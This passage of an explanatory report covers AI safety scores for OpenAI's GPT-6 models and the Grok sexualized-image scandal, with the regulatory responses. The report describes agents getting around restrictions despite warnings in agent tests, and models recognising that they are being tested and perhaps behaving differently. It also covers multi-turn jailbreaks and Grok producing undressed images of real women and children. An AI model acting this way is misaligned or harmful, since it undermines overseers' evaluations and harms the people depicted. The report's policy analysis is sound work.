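| Emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.987 |

The scores for eating disorders are the most worrying. Until August, the model failed on more than a third of these difficult conversations. The later rise from 0.635 to 0.808 looks real, although OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions. If the test has about 100 prompts, as seems likely from the scores, the rise would be significant by the usual standard. OpenAI may have meant only declines or used a stricter test.

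On October 8, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI had updated the models only the day before, so most of the testing presumably involved older ones. Common Sense Media also assessed the whole product, including age-specific protections outside the model that OpenAI's scores leave out.

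### The October 2026 update

On October 7, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, with GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a test called MentalHealthBench alongside the simulated conversations and reports how the models perform in cases that users have flagged. User complaints still influence development, here by helping OpenAI test for the model's mistakes.

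OpenAI revised its safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence using lessons from real use, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (Bao, 2026). OpenAI also trained the models to use a conversation's history to recognise risks that a single prompt would not reveal. Both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however much effort the attacker was allowed.

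On prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed less than half as often. On prompts about dual-use subjects, the score rose from 0.945 to 0.971. Cybersecurity safety scores stayed about the same.

How reassuring such scores are depends on the prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models, with the help of safeguards around them, refused more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, so it was rarely overcautious. OpenAI and SecureBio probably disagree about which requests are dangerous, but a gap this large is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the tests.

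The new models also improved in tests of whether they stay within limits when working as agents. At the highest reasoning effort, Luna got around a restriction despite a warning in 15.9% of cases, down from 27%, and Sol did so in 28%, down from 34%. These rates are still high, although the tests leave out the controls that a real product would have.

Bao also cites OpenAI's observation that as its models become more capable, they more often recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes mistake an obstacle set up by the testers for an attack by a third party. A better score may therefore partly reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

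## Grok's image editing: restrictions added after the harm, and what the law requires

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI kept Grok's image tool running after people used the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs at the turn of 2026. It restricted the tool in steps while regulators in several countries opened investigations. By the end of the year, the European Union had banned companies from offering such tools without adequate safeguards.

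### How the images spread

xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users can ask the account to alter a photo, and it posts the result for everyone to see. Musk had always presented Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and in August 2025 xAI gave it a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. On December 29, The Independent reports, X offered users a feature for altering photos of real people. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

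Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to estimate how many of the new images were sexualized, and checked a selection by hand.

Others made their own estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, analysed a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examines images from the last week of December. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's images for Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

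| Estimate by | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
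| Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |

The 41% and 65% figures rest on different definitions. The Center also counted men and children, and it classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. The gap is too large to be sampling error, which is below one percentage point for a random sample of 20,000.

Its sample included 101 sexualized images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That percentage isn't comparable with the estimate because it includes images that weren't sexualized and people who looked 18, the age of an adult. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*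 (2026) adds that Google's Gemini judged the ages.

None of these totals is a count of nonconsensual images, because nobody can tell from a picture alone whether the person in it agreed. But if the true number were half the lowest estimate, it would still be about 900,000 images in nine days.

The newspaper's method suggests that detecting the images was not the main obstacle. Conger and colleagues apparently sorted half a million of Grok's pictures with tools that anyone can get, since they link to the documentation for OpenAI's free moderation classifier when describing their models. xAI could have run a similar check before its own account published each picture, although the reporters don't say how many harmless images it would have blocked.

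### What xAI restricted, and what remained possible

On January 8 (January 9 according to The Independent), X introduced its first restriction, limiting image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but The Record reported on January 12 that the creation of sexual images of people who had not consented had slowed without stopping.

Limiting a feature to paying users is quick to do, but it is a crude safeguard because it depends on who is asking rather than what they ask for. Subscribers could continue as before, while non-subscribers lost harmless uses too. About 35% of the images in the Center's sample, equivalent to 1.6 million on X, were not sexualized.

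The second set of restrictions targeted the requests themselves. On January 14, X said that nobody could now prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) confirms that the limits on editing applied to all users. X also blocked some functions in places where the content is illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. A regional block may satisfy a national law, but it does little to protect the person in the photo, because people elsewhere can still make and share the picture.

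Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in some other close-fitting clothes. xAI had restricted this public account but not Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes reports that the app still undressed real people.

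Later reports found further problems. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That article appeared in October but doesn't date the finding, so it isn't evidence of how Grok behaved that month. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation into explicit pictures still available on xAI's platform. Some of those may have been old, since blocking new requests doesn't delete existing pictures. The company also had to find and remove them.

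### xAI's account

X at first put the responsibility on users. In an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. A spokesperson said the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends the accounts involved. When it announced the January 14 restrictions, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered questions from Conger and colleagues.

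Suspending accounts can deter repeat offenders, but comparing Grok's users with people who upload images leaves out xAI's role. xAI's model made each picture and its account published it, so the harm had happened before anyone could review the user. ChatGPT's image generator, by contrast, has a monitor that checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

xAI could also have switched the feature off, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024. Narrower restrictions did preserve harmless uses during the repair. But Google's inaccurate pictures were mostly an embarrassment, while xAI was dealing with sexual images of identifiable women and children, which would have justified a much higher cost to other users.

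Staffing may help explain why the repair was slow and incomplete. According to internal documents cited in Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, two or three people worked on preventing major harms for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users late that year. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. Outsiders can't easily establish the motive, but a team that small would have struggled to label examples, retrain classifiers and test several products at once.

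### Where the investigations stand

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but continued the case to find out what had gone wrong. It also tested Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

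On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content without making findings on them, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

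Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, though it planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers what people encounter on services where users share content, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. xAI's January restrictions didn't cover that service either. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

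The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The case was still unresolved on December 3, 2026. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't leave an integrated chatbot out of its risk assessment.

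Other governments acted faster but more bluntly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. Blocking a chatbot immediately stops the abuse from that country, but it also takes the tool away from everyone who used it for something else. Conger and colleagues also list the United States among the countries that started investigations, but Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on January 19 that the tool was still operating there with limited government intervention.

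### Duties to report or remove, and duties to improve

A company can report an incident or delete a picture without changing the safeguard that failed. Laws that apply after release differ mainly in whether they also require the company to fix the safeguard.

| Law | Duty to report or remove | Duty to improve the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | None |
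| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Follow their own safety framework and review it every year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Follow their own safety framework |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
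| EU AI Act, ban on intimate deepfake systems, since December 2, 2026 | No separate reporting duty | Prevent such images reliably and correct reported misuse |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must quickly take down illegal content they know about | Take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and also made it a crime to publish such images without consent. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so that duty did not yet apply when Grok's pictures spread. The process would have helped individual victims, but they would have had to find each picture and ask for its removal. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more sexualized images during the 48 hours a platform has to act on one request. Platforms must also try to remove identical copies, but that duty doesn't cover new edits of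 the same photo.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address much larger disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Grok's images would not have counted as a critical safety incident. Even if they had, a 15-day reporting deadline counted from December 31 would have fallen on January 15, after both sets of restrictions. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on January 3, five days before the first restrictions. A shorter deadline might help a regulator intervene, but neither law specifies what the developer must repair. California can, however, fine a developer that breaks the commitments in its own framework, including any commitment to fix weaknesses.

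The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models connects reporting to repair more closely. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Signatories of that chapter agree to monitor their models after release, write a model report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and update the report if something undermines that explanation. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months. A first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

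If a developer can no longer justify the risks, it has to add safeguards or restrict the model. The code focuses on four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions sexual abuse images only among other risks that developers should consider. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, started enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

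The new EU ban directly addresses the Grok problem. It prohibits systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general tools if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. Providers can still offer general tools that have adequate safeguards, which must both prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

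The lawmakers' explanation of the law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, isn't binding on its own but guides courts. It lists data cleaning, refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider whose safeguards were adequate in 2026 could therefore break the law later by leaving them unchanged while others improved theirs.

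The standard for a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, so regulators may expect less of an open-weight developer than of a company that runs its own image generator. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final text largely reflects this position for providers, as long as they also respond to known misuse.

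For adults, the ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. It excludes realistic pictures of a partly nude person if no intimate parts are visible, so many of the bikini pictures counted in the January estimates would fall outside it. Other laws may still apply to them, including data protection law and the Digital Services Act.

The AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for AI built into a very large platform, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It can demand information, inspect companies and impose fines. X's use of Grok should fall within that power, so one European regulator, rather than 27 national ones, could examine Grok's safeguards.

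### Whether the duties come too late

Critics of refining safeguards after release can cite Grok as a case in which a foreseeable mistake harmed the public. Reporting, removal and correction all begin after someone has made a picture, and the person in it can't be sure that every copy is gone. Investigations are even slower, and the EU's ban took effect eleven months after the images spread.

The harm was common enough that the usual reply, that testing before launch misses rare harms, is weak here. About 0.5% of the images in the Center's sample were sexualized images of children. A test of 1,000 requests like those users sent in January would have had a better than 99% chance of producing at least one. xAI couldn't have known the exact mix of requests in advance, but websites that undress people in photos had existed for years, so testers could easily have thought to try the same thing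 with Grok.

This supports testing before launch, but not necessarily writing detailed safeguards into law. The EU's experience shows how quickly a fixed list can become outdated. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its list of banned practices did not include tools for making sexual deepfakes, and neither did the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added them in March 2026, after the Grok scandal. The EU also postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, partly because the technical standards for them were not ready.

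A fixed safeguard can become outdated even faster. A rule written for generators that worked only from text might have required a good check on prompts without covering edits to uploaded photos, so a company could have complied without addressing the problem. OpenAI added its combined check of photo and prompt for such edits in September 2026.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by regulating when a company must assess risks instead of which filter it must use. The Online Safety Act already requires platforms to reassess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing their service. Letting a chatbot publicly edit strangers' photos looks like such a change. Ofcom is investigating whether X's risk assessments were adequate but has made no finding.

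Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before it had fully enforced the Digital Services Act. This objection is persuasive for Grok's account on X, which existing law already covered. The case for new rules is stronger for standalone tools. In Britain, Ofcom can't investigate the Grok app for making the images. In the EU, the AI Act now applies to undressing websites that are far too small to fall under the strictest platform duties.

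Those websites will also show whether a flexible standard works. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest were still online on December 2, and outsiders could not verify their safeguards. To judge whether a safeguard is adequate, regulators will have to test it themselves, as Ofcom did with Grok, and test it again when the product changes.
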